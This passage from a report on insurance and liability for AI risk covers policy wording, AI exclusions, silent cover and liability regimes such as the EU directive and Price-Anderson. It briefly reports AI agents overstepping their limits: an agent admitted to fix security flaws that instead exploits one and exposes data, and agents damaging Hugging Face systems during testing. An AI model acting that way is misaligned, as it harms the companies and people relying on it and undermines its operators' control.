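Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of assets and $750 million of reserves, which leaves $250 million of capital. A fall in share prices would cost it $80 million, and an AI catastrophe would bring $180 million of claims. The insurer could survive either loss alone, but together they would cost $260 million and leave it insolvent. The square-root method in the American formula would combine the two into $197 million, so the insurer would appear to have capital to spare. Insurers hold more bonds than shares,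 which limits this danger, but bonds can also fall in value if lenders lose confidence in companies that borrowed to build data centres.

Something similar happened to United Medical Protection, Australia's largest medical defence organisation, which insured doctors against malpractice claims. The cost of claims had been rising since the mid-1990s. Then HIH, one of its major reinsurers, failed, and financial markets fell after the attacks of September 2001. United Medical Protection entered provisional liquidation in May 2002, and doctors threatened to stop working in hospitals.

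A developer that relied on investors to pay for a disaster would be even more exposed. If it were worth $200 billion, it could raise $5 billion by selling shares equal to 2.5% of the company. If the disaster cut its value to $20 billion, it would have to sell 25% to raise the same amount, assuming anyone was willing to buy.

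## Policy wording that limits what an insurer owes

An insurer can also reduce the capital it needs by promising less. After asbestos and pollution claims arose under decades-old policies, liability insurers rewrote their contracts to restrict when a policy pays, how much it pays and which causes of loss it covers. They are now restricting coverage for AI risks in the same ways.

### Which year's policy pays

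Until the 1980s, nearly all general liability policies were *occurrence* policies, which cover injuries that happen during the policy year, however late the victim sues. A *claims-made* policy covers claims made during the policy year, if the injury happened after a *retroactive date* named in the policy. American insurers introduced a standard claims-made form for general liability in 1986. Most general liability buyers kept occurrence policies, but claims-made policies became normal for professional and cyber insurance.

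Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI system in 2026 to design a safety guard for a machine. The guard fails and injures a worker in 2027, and the worker sues in 2031.

| Type of policy | Policy that pays | What could leave the manufacturer without cover |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 2027 | An AI exclusion in the 2027 policy, or earlier claims that used up its limit |
| Claims-made | 2031 | An AI exclusion in the 2031 policy, a retroactive date after the injury, or no policy in 2031 |
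| Claims-made, if the manufacturer reported the accident in 2027 | Usually 2027 | An AI exclusion in the 2027 policy |

The 2026 policy pays in none of these cases, even though the manufacturer used the AI that year. In professional insurance, however, the retroactive date usually applies to the date of the mistake rather than the date of the injury, so a retroactive date of 1 January 2027 would leave the manufacturer's designers without cover for mistakes they made in 2026.

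An insurer that first adds an AI exclusion in 2028 still owes this claim under its 2027 occurrence policy, but would owe nothing under a 2031 claims-made policy with the same exclusion. Exclusions therefore limit what an insurer owes much sooner on claims-made business, while old occurrence policies can keep producing losses for decades, as they did with asbestos.

Claims-made cover also limits an insurer's loss when it sets the price too low. Suppose claims always arrive four years after the injury, and each year's injuries cost $20 million instead of the $10 million the insurer assumed. The insurer starts selling cover in 2027 and discovers the error when the first claims arrive in 2031. If it sold occurrence policies, it has underpriced five years of cover and is $50 million short. If it sold claims-made policies, it is $10 million short and can raise the price for 2032. The clients bear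 the difference, through higher premiums or by losing their cover just as the claims begin to arrive.

In 2025 Chubb and Zurich began to offer large companies up to $100 million of claims-made cover on top of their ordinary liability insurance. Chubb (2025) presented this as a response to escalating claims. The reinsurer is National Indemnity, which had taken on Lloyd's old asbestos liabilities.

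### Limits and the number of events

A *sublimit* sets a lower cap for one type of loss within a policy's overall limit, such as $250,000 for AI errors in a $5 million cyber policy. An *aggregation clause* determines which losses count as one event.

Suppose a firm's chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 1,000 customers, who lose $10,000 each. The firm's policy pays up to $1 million per event and $5 million a year. The table shows what the insurer owes.

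| Deductible per event | If all the losses are one event | If each loss is a separate event |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| $20,000 | $1 million | Nothing |

Either the insurer or the policyholder could therefore gain from treating the losses as one event, depending on the deductible. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, which is little help when a chatbot talks to customers in forty countries over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy name the factor the losses share, for example by treating all false answers from one faulty dataset as a single loss.

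### The pollution and asbestos exclusions

In 1970 American insurers began to exclude pollution from general liability policies unless it was "sudden and accidental". Courts disagreed about whether "sudden" meant quick or merely unexpected, so some insurers had to pay for chemicals that had leaked into the ground for years. In the mid-1980s insurers removed the exception, and many began to exclude asbestos too.

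Even the stricter pollution exclusion led to disputes, such as whether fumes from a faulty heater count as pollution. Asbestos was easier to exclude because it is a specific group of minerals. AI is more like pollution because it is a broad category that can play a small part in many ordinary accidents.

### Silent cover

Silent cover means that a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI, so the insurer takes on the risk without charging for it. Suppose AI errors cause five losses of $1 million a year in the pool of 1,000 firms, on top of the ten losses the insurer expected. The insurer still collects $14.5 million in premiums, but its losses and expenses rise to $18 million.

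The reserve is too low for the same reason. If the insurer sets aside 40% of its expected losses for claims it has not yet heard about, it reserves $4 million when it needs $6 million. An insurer that doesn't record which claims involve AI may take years to find out why its reserve is short.

Silent cover can work in an insurer's favor. If a firm's AI makes fewer or less costly mistakes than the staff it replaces, the old premium is more than enough. Trout and colleagues expect problems where AI raises average losses or makes losses more extreme.

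Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The estimate comes from a fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon, which employs three of their report's listed contributors. Nobody can have measured the share precisely, because Trout and colleagues also say that many insurers probably don't know how exposed they are. The figure is more likely an informed judgment that very few policies mentioned AI agents. Insurers also wouldn't necessarily pay 90% of the losses, since each claim would depend on wording that nobody wrote with AI in mind.

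It can be unclear whether a cyber insurance policy covers a loss caused by an AI agent. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes an agent that a company has allowed into its network to repair security flaws. If the agent instead exploits a flaw and exposes private data, there is no conventional hacker. Many cyber policies require unauthorized access, and there may have been none.

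Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns clients that one event can also fall under several policies at once. If an insurer has sold a firm three policies, covering cyber, professional and general liability, with limits of $5 million each, it could owe up to $15 million for one AI failure unless the wording prevents the limits from adding up.

Insurers had a similar problem with "silent cyber". According to Leung and colleagues, Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to explicitly include or exclude cyber losses by 2020. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI.

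### Standard exclusions for general liability

General liability policies cover a business against claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. Most American insurers base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table follows Verisk's summary, as given in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

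| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

The text of CG 40 48, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), has two sentences. One removes the cover, and the other defines generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what a system can do, so it could apply to a chatbot that a firm uses only to sort its files. It also does not distinguish between a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that moves money.

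Many insurers have prepared to use these forms. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for AI exclusions by the end of July 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. Insurers that had filed by April included Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

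The count does not fully support the second article's headline. An insurer that files one form in every state creates about fifty records, so 2,369 records could represent fewer than fifty nationwide filings. A filing also permits an insurer to add the exclusion to a policy but doesn't require it to. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

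State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

The ISO forms may matter less at first than the number of AI lawsuits suggests. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI suits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025 and that patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases. General liability policies normally exclude patent claims anyway, and they seldom cover discrimination or misleading statements to investors. They do cover physical injury, and that coverage would matter more if AI systems controlled more machines or influenced more medical decisions.

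### Broader exclusions

Berkley has gone much further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the managers of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies when a firm fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI. Harrington observes in *AI Exclusions* that such a clause would make the policy useless if it said "computers" instead of "artificial intelligence".

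Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote another wording that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" a firm's use of generative AI. They are lawyers for policyholders, so they have reason to stress the widest reading, but the phrase is hard to read narrowly.

Leung and colleagues compared the exclusions against their list of 55 AI threats. Berkley's ruled out 39, and those in policies for architects and engineers ruled out 33. The ISO forms ruled out only three, but Leung and colleagues counted just the threats the wording directly names and expect the forms to exclude more in practice.

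Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their cover. A Marsh executive told Claims Journal that underwriters see the importance of a product that covers AI events, and QBE said it still covers ordinary cyber incidents involving AI. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many clients. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are also adding explicit AI cover, while American ones focus on exclusions.

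### Policies written for AI

A firm that loses AI cover can try to buy it back. The table gives examples from Leung and colleagues' list. They are based on public descriptions, which may suggest broader cover than the contracts provide.

| Product | Available since | What leads to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | 2018 | A model performs worse than its seller guaranteed |
| Armilla's AI liability policy | April 2025 | The firm faces claims over an AI error, such as a false answer |
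| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy | July 2025 | An AI agent fails and causes a loss |
| Coalition's deepfake endorsement | December 2025 | A deepfake impersonates someone, and the firm has to respond |

The Armilla policy offers up to $25 million in coverage, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's offers up to $50 million. Trout, who works for the latter company, and colleagues say the largest businesses will need 10 to 100 times as much, and call the current products expensive and often narrow.

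The different triggers leave gaps. Coalition's endorsement covers the cost of responding to a deepfake, but whether an insurer replaces money stolen in a fraud like the one at Arup still depends on the wording of the firm's crime policy. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers staff who use AI tools without permission, and none designed for the failure of one model used by many insurers' clients.

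Small firms may have fewer choices. Rosanes reported in August that no *admitted* policy, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaced the cover contractors were losing. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, so the gap may be narrower than Rosanes suggests.

### The case for and against broad exclusions

Exclusions stop an insurer from covering risks it hasn't priced, which protects its other policyholders as well as its shareholders. If the pool's insurer excluded AI errors, it would avoid the $3.5 million annual shortfall and the much larger loss from a shared failure. Lam argues that without exclusions some underwriters might refuse to cover a business at all. A contractor is better off with a policy that covers falls and fires but excludes AI than with no policy. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a healthy correction because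 a clear refusal at least tells a firm it needs other cover.

That benefit depends on the firm noticing the exclusion. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI. Many firms in the Geneva Association's survey assumed they already had cover, so they could easily miss a new exclusion.

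Broad exclusions may also replace one uncertainty with another. Suppose a contractor uses AI only to estimate the materials for a roof. A worker then installs the roof badly, and it collapses. The insurer could say the loss arose out of AI, while the contractor could blame the installation. American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, but many read "arising out of" broadly. Insurance Journal reported in July that there was still no leading case on the new exclusions.

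The problem will grow as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Nick Studer, an executive at the broker Marsh, said that where AI merely extends an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in opposing exclusions because they earn money by arranging cover, but insurers face the same difficulty in applying them.

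A narrower exclusion for failures of a shared model would deal with the largest danger and leave most AI losses insured. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, but they warn that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way a client set it up. An insurer using such an exclusion therefore has to require clients to keep those logs.

Exclusions also deprive insurers of the claims data they need for pricing. An insurer that excludes AI sees few AI claims, apart from those it disputes, so it has no reason based on its own record to return to the market. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as a market exit "with no clear path to re-entry". Silent cover is little better, because insurers record AI claims together with other claims.

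A low sublimit would preserve some of the data. If each of the 1,000 firms had a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million AI loss, an insurer with a $100,000 sublimit would pay an average of $1,000 per firm a year. The insurer would receive about ten claims a year that it could identify as AI losses, and it would owe $100 million if every firm suffered one such loss in the same year. The firms, or the people they harmed, would bear the other $900,000 of each loss.

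## What the record implies for AI liability law

When an insurance policy excludes or caps an AI loss, liability law determines whether the developer, the deployer or the person harmed bears the uninsured part. The law can also require a company to show in advance that it could pay.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to pay what a court might order. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its expected cost is $0.1 billion a year. The victims, or whoever rescues them, bear the other $0.9 billion.

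This weakens the developer's reasons to be careful. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the developer only $50 million. The developer might still pay for it out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but the threat of lawsuits alone would not be enough.

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive, provided that insurers charge safer developers less. For the safety measure to pay for itself, the developer would need $50 billion of cover on top of its own assets:

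0.5% × ($50 billion + $10 billion) = $300 million

That is more than the "low tens of billions" that Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay. Insurance works better for a deployer with $1 million of assets whose agent could cause $20 million of harm, because specialist AI policies already offer limits of that size.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and one of its recitals treats AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

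An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive leaves out most of the business losses that insurers worry about. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data outside professional use. It would not help a firm whose accounts an AI agent had corrupted or an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool.

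In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault under national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such a law back, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act sufficient.

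The new product liability rules may also start late in some countries, because national parliaments must first write them into law. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mainly on state laws on negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents show who pays for damage by an AI agent, or how careful a developer has to be.

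Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let individuals and state attorneys general sue in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds.
- A bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
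- Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Other drafts would limit state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal for a three-year ban on state laws governing the development of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. An override could leave injured people worse off if it also applied to ordinary state negligence claims.

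The Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Most of these proposals concern who can sue and on what grounds, but a plaintiff who wins will recover little if the developer cannot pay.

### The American nuclear scheme

Congress faced that problem in the 1950s with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners bear all liability to the public for nuclear accidents, up to a limit. The table shows who would pay after an accident at one reactor, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

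| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Charge after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion would come to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the money would take just over four years. After an accident causing $50 billion of damage, nearly $34 billion would depend on Congress.

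The first layer of nuclear insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium in 2025 as $1.5 million per site, or 0.3% of the $500 million limit. Trout expects insurers to charge AI developers 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophe cover, so the same amount of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year.

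The upper layers have never had to pay. The costliest American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the insurers had $140 million available. They handled the claims well and advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. This shows only that the first layer works. Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation in 2011, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

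Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar regime for developers of frontier AI models. It would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or harm to critical infrastructure. For these events the developer's liability would be:

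- strict, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness
- exclusive, so that nobody else would owe them money
- limited to a fixed maximum, with compulsory insurance behind it

### Fault or strict liability

Under a fault rule, victims must prove the defendant was careless. The asbestos forecasts suggest that this requirement makes losses harder to predict, because actuaries forecast illness better than they forecast what courts and claimants would do. Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 failures that each cost someone $100,000. If victims can prove fault in 10% to 40% of cases, the insurer owes $10 million to $40 million. If 70% to 90% succeed under strict liability, the insurer owes $70 million to $90 million. The premium is then much higher, but the insurer's estimate is less likely to be wrong by a large factor.

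Trout favours strict liability because developers can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models act more independently. Opponents worry that strict liability would slow the adoption of AI systems that are safer than what they replace. Trout acknowledges this concern and says researchers are unsure how large the effect would be.

Fault rules can also require more than an industry's usual precautions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not have one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for ignoring a cheap safeguard that its competitors also ignored. Voluntary safety standards can therefore matter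 in court.

In asbestos litigation, strict liability also made it easier for lawyers to bring claims in bulk for people with no impairment. A strict rule for AI would therefore need to define clearly which harms qualify. Trout's definition partly does this by limiting strict liability to catastrophes and near-catastrophes, but litigants could still dispute whether an event "easily could have" caused catastrophic losses.

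The EU directive takes a middle position. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. AI developers may often rely on this defence, since their models' behaviour can surprise even them.

### One responsible party or several

Under Price-Anderson, all liability for an accident falls on reactor owners, no matter which supplier made the faulty part. This lets insurers exclude nuclear accidents from every other American property and liability policy, so they know which policies an accident will affect.

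Suppose a faulty model causes $2 billion of harm to the customers of 500 deployers, or $4 million per deployer. If victims can sue either the developer or the deployer, the developer needs $2 billion of cover and the deployers need another $2 billion between them. Insurers must hold capital against $4 billion of limits, although the victims can collect only $2 billion. If the law places all the liability on the developer, $2 billion of cover is enough. Placing it there also avoids much of the cost of defendants suing one another.

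The main argument against this is that a deployer can make a model more dangerous, for example by letting an agent move money without approval. A deployer that never pays has less reason to be careful. Trout replies that deployers have less influence as models become more autonomous. That may be true of a failure inside the model, but it is less convincing when the deployer chose the agent's permissions.

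Kierans and colleagues point out that under nuclear law, an operator is liable for harm caused by third parties, including some deliberate attacks, if its security was inadequate. They suggest treating AI developers similarly when others misuse their models.

The EU directive instead allows several companies to be liable for the same damage, and the victim can collect the whole amount from any of them. A developer that supplies a faulty model as part of another company's product can be liable alongside that company. A deployer that substantially modifies a model counts as a manufacturer itself.

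The AI LEAD Act falls between the two approaches. A deployer that did not misuse or alter the product could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The solvency condition protects victims because they could still sue the deployer if the developer went bankrupt. But an insurer of deployers would owe nothing for years and could then face claims against hundreds of clients at once if the developer failed. Asbestos bankruptcies shifted claims to other defendants in a similar way.

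For ordinary AI losses, shared liability between developers and deployers seems better, because deployers have real control over how they use a model. Placing all liability on the developer makes more sense for a failure that affects many deployers at once, because the main difficulty then is the accumulation of losses.

### Caps on liability

A cap on liability sets the largest possible claim in advance. Insurers can already limit their exposure through policy limits, so they need a cap only if the law requires developers to insure everything they might owe. The cap then determines how much cover developers must obtain.

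Raising a cap affects the expected cost much less than the capital. In the earlier Pareto example with a tail index of 1, a $1 billion limit gave an expected payment of $7.9 million per loss. With a cap of $200 billion, it is:

$1 million × (1 + ln 200,000) ≈ $13.2 million

The expected payment rises by two-thirds, but the largest possible payment rises 200-fold, and somebody has to hold capital against it.

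Trout argues that a liability cap weakens incentives less than it appears to, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. A cap well above the developer's assets, with matching insurance, would make the developer pay for more of the risk. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mostly reduce their activity.

Critics of Price-Anderson call its limit an unjustified subsidy. The reactor owner does not pay for the risk above $16.3 billion, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is. A similar cap would make AI look cheaper than it is, and the public would bear the risk above the cap without anyone having calculated it. The EU directive forbids caps, whether set by contract or national law, so a developer cannot rely on the liability limits in its business terms against an injured person's claim under the directive.

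The case for a liability cap is weak unless lawmakers also require developers to have enough insurance or assets to pay damages up to the cap. A developer with $10 billion in assets, no insurance and a $200 billion cap can still pay only $10 billion.

### Time limits for slow injuries

Under the EU directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A final limit, normally ten years, also applies. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that this limit runs from when the product goes on the market and extends to 25 years if medical evidence shows that symptoms are slow to emerge.

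In the earlier invented example, the claims of 100,000 asbestos workers eventually cost $200 million. If all the asbestos came onto the market in 1960, when they started work, a final limit of ten years would exclude every claim. A 25-year limit would allow about $30 million of claims, assuming they are spread evenly within each decade, but would still exclude most people with mesothelioma.

A 25-year limit on claims may be long enough to cover psychological injuries that AI causes to children. A child harmed by a chatbot that went on the market in 2027 could sue until 2052, if doctors agree that the symptoms were slow to appear. Courts have not yet decided how the rule applies to psychological harm.

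A long time limit for bringing claims is expensive for insurers, who cannot reliably forecast claims that far ahead. They will probably sell claims-made cover, so the developer will need to keep buying insurance for as long as its old products can lead to claims. If it closes in year 12, people who fall ill in year 20 may have no company to sue and no policy to cover their claims. Lawmakers could require a company that closes to buy cover for later claims or leave money in a fund. Either requirement would be difficult to enforce after a bankruptcy, so the company should start paying for it while it is solvent.

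### Compulsory insurance and its critics

Trout argues for compulsory insurance first because AI developers may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. The argument also draws on the winner's curse, since the developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium makes them pay now for losses they might otherwise ignore. Requiring every developer to buy cover also protects the insurer from adverse selection.

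Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. In a later paper, Trout, who by then worked for an AI insurance company, recommends an insurance requirement that would cover only catastrophic risks, encourage a specialist insurer or mutual, and bar developers from using a captive that insures nobody else. With such a captive, a developer would in effect judge its own risk, as Ranson did at the Equitable.

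The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff doubt that liability and insurance would make AI much safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the example of cyber insurance. Many people expected it to improve companies' security, but it did so only to a limited extent. One reason, according to their earlier research with Daniel Woods, is that lawyers often discourage written reports after a breach because plaintiffs might use them in court, so the insurer learns little about what went wrong. AI companies would have the same reason not to write down what their investigations find.

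Trout acknowledges that insurers in other fields have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking or the hiding of information, but blames much of this on competition. An insurer that pays for research helps its rivals, and it loses clients if it makes strict demands. A single insurer for a few developers would have neither problem.

The nuclear record supports that reply only in part. Reactor owners had both a single liability insurer and a government regulator that could close their plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from the insurer. A single insurer could also become too cautious or too complacent, and developers would have no other insurer to turn to.

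Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts are a stronger argument against relying on insurance to prevent harm than against requiring it so that victims receive money. Even cyber insurers that did little to improve security have paid claims. A lawmaker could require insurance for compensation and leave safety rules to a regulator.

The Price-Anderson statute, in the text published by OpenJurist, accepts private insurance, contractual indemnities, self-insurance or other proof of financial responsibility for the first layer. For AI, an indemnity from a customer or parent company would be weak proof, because that company could fail in the same disaster. Shares in other AI companies could lose their value in it too. Government bonds held in a separate account would be safer, but expensive for a developer that needs its cash for chips.

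### Industry mutuals

The second layer of Price-Anderson works like a mutual insurer without a fund. If one reactor has an accident, every owner pays the same charge per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor therefore pays only about 1% of that layer, so the charge itself gives that owner little reason to be careful.

The discipline came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety practices. Reactor owners must join it to belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that insures their own property. Trout recounts that when a power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal. Trout attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, the threat of regulation and the damage one bad accident would do to public trust in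 the whole industry.

AI developers share the last of these concerns, but there are few of them and they compete directly. To raise $15 billion after an accident, the owners of 95 reactors would pay $158 million per reactor, while five AI developers would pay $3 billion each, possibly just after the accident had cut their share prices. For decades, most reactor owners were regional monopolies and had little to lose by sharing what they knew. An AI developer might use a safety inspection to learn a rival's methods or delay the rival's next model.

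A mutual could still work if independent staff did the inspections and members paid in advance. It should also charge more to members with worse safety records, whereas Price-Anderson's charge is equal for all.

### Compensation trusts

A trust or fund can compensate injured people without each of them having to sue. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, paid for by a small tax on each dose. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, discusses vaccine and nuclear schemes as possible models for AI harms that cross borders. The EU directive lets member states set up funds to compensate victims when the defendant is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue.

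The Manville Trust received roughly seven times as many claims as forecast, and an AI compensation fund could make a similar error. Suppose a fund has $1 billion and expects 100,000 claims of $10,000 each. If 700,000 people claim, it can pay each of them only about $1,430. If it pays the first 100,000 in full, the other 600,000 get nothing. A new fund should therefore pay only part of each claim at first, then pay more once it can better estimate how many people will claim.

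A compensation scheme also needs strict medical or financial criteria from the start. Claims filed with the Manville asbestos trust rose and fell as its rules on X-rays changed. Setting criteria is harder for AI than for vaccines, because doctors can list the recognised vaccine injuries and how soon after a dose they appear, while no such list exists for harm from chatbots.

A fund makes the most sense for a specific harm that affects many people in a similar way, after a developer has failed. A general fund for all AI harm would have little to guide it in weighing claims as different as a suicide, a wrongful arrest and a lost deposit. A levy on AI use could pay for a fund, but a flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same rate.

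### State backstops and uninsurable harm

Governments often end up paying for losses that exceed private insurance, whether or not they have promised to. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States agreed to share the cost of large terrorism losses so that insurers would sell cover again. A similar agreement for AI losses could keep insurers from withdrawing cover.

A government backstop for AI disasters subsidizes AI companies if they don't pay for it. Suppose a government promises to cover losses above $16 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster whose losses exceed that threshold by $100 billion. The promise is worth $100 million a year, before any charge for uncertainty, or $1 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. Tran asks why the public should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly produce a public good. But without an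 explicit promise, companies may still expect a rescue and take less care. An explicit backstop at least lets the government charge for the coverage.

Some harm is too large for any government to compensate. If a disaster kills much of the population or destroys the courts, nobody will be able to sue afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a far worse, uninsurable one, the court should add punitive damages for that risk.

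Suppose a developer runs a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the same carelessness also leads to about five smaller accidents a year that reach court, an extra $20 million in damages in each case would make the developer pay the full expected cost of the disaster.

This method covers risks that neither insurance nor a cap can deal with, but it requires a probability for an event that has never happened. Four years without a poisoned coding assistant were compatible with prices that differed 25-fold, and juries would have no better data than actuaries do. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would relax. The method also fails completely if the disaster comes before any smaller accident.

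In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure developers against uninsurable disasters from AI and charge them fees based on surveys of experts, including the developers' own. Developers would pay before any accident, so the scheme would not depend on a warning. But the fees would still depend on opinion, and the experts with the most information would often work for the companies that pay them.

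Neither proposal produces an actuarially fair price, but either could be better than the present price of zero, as long as lawmakers treat the amount as a policy choice and do not use it to decide that a developer is safe.

### Damage during testing

An AI agent can also cause damage during testing, before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The owner of an outside system usually has no contract with the developer covering the test, so the developer's standard liability cap does not apply. But the owner still needs a legal basis for its claim.

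The EU directive would rarely allow a claim over an unreleased model, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Someone could argue that commercial testing within the EU puts a model into service, since the directive also covers products that a company makes for its own use. Even then, only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers were damaged would have to sue under other national rules, which often require proof of fault.

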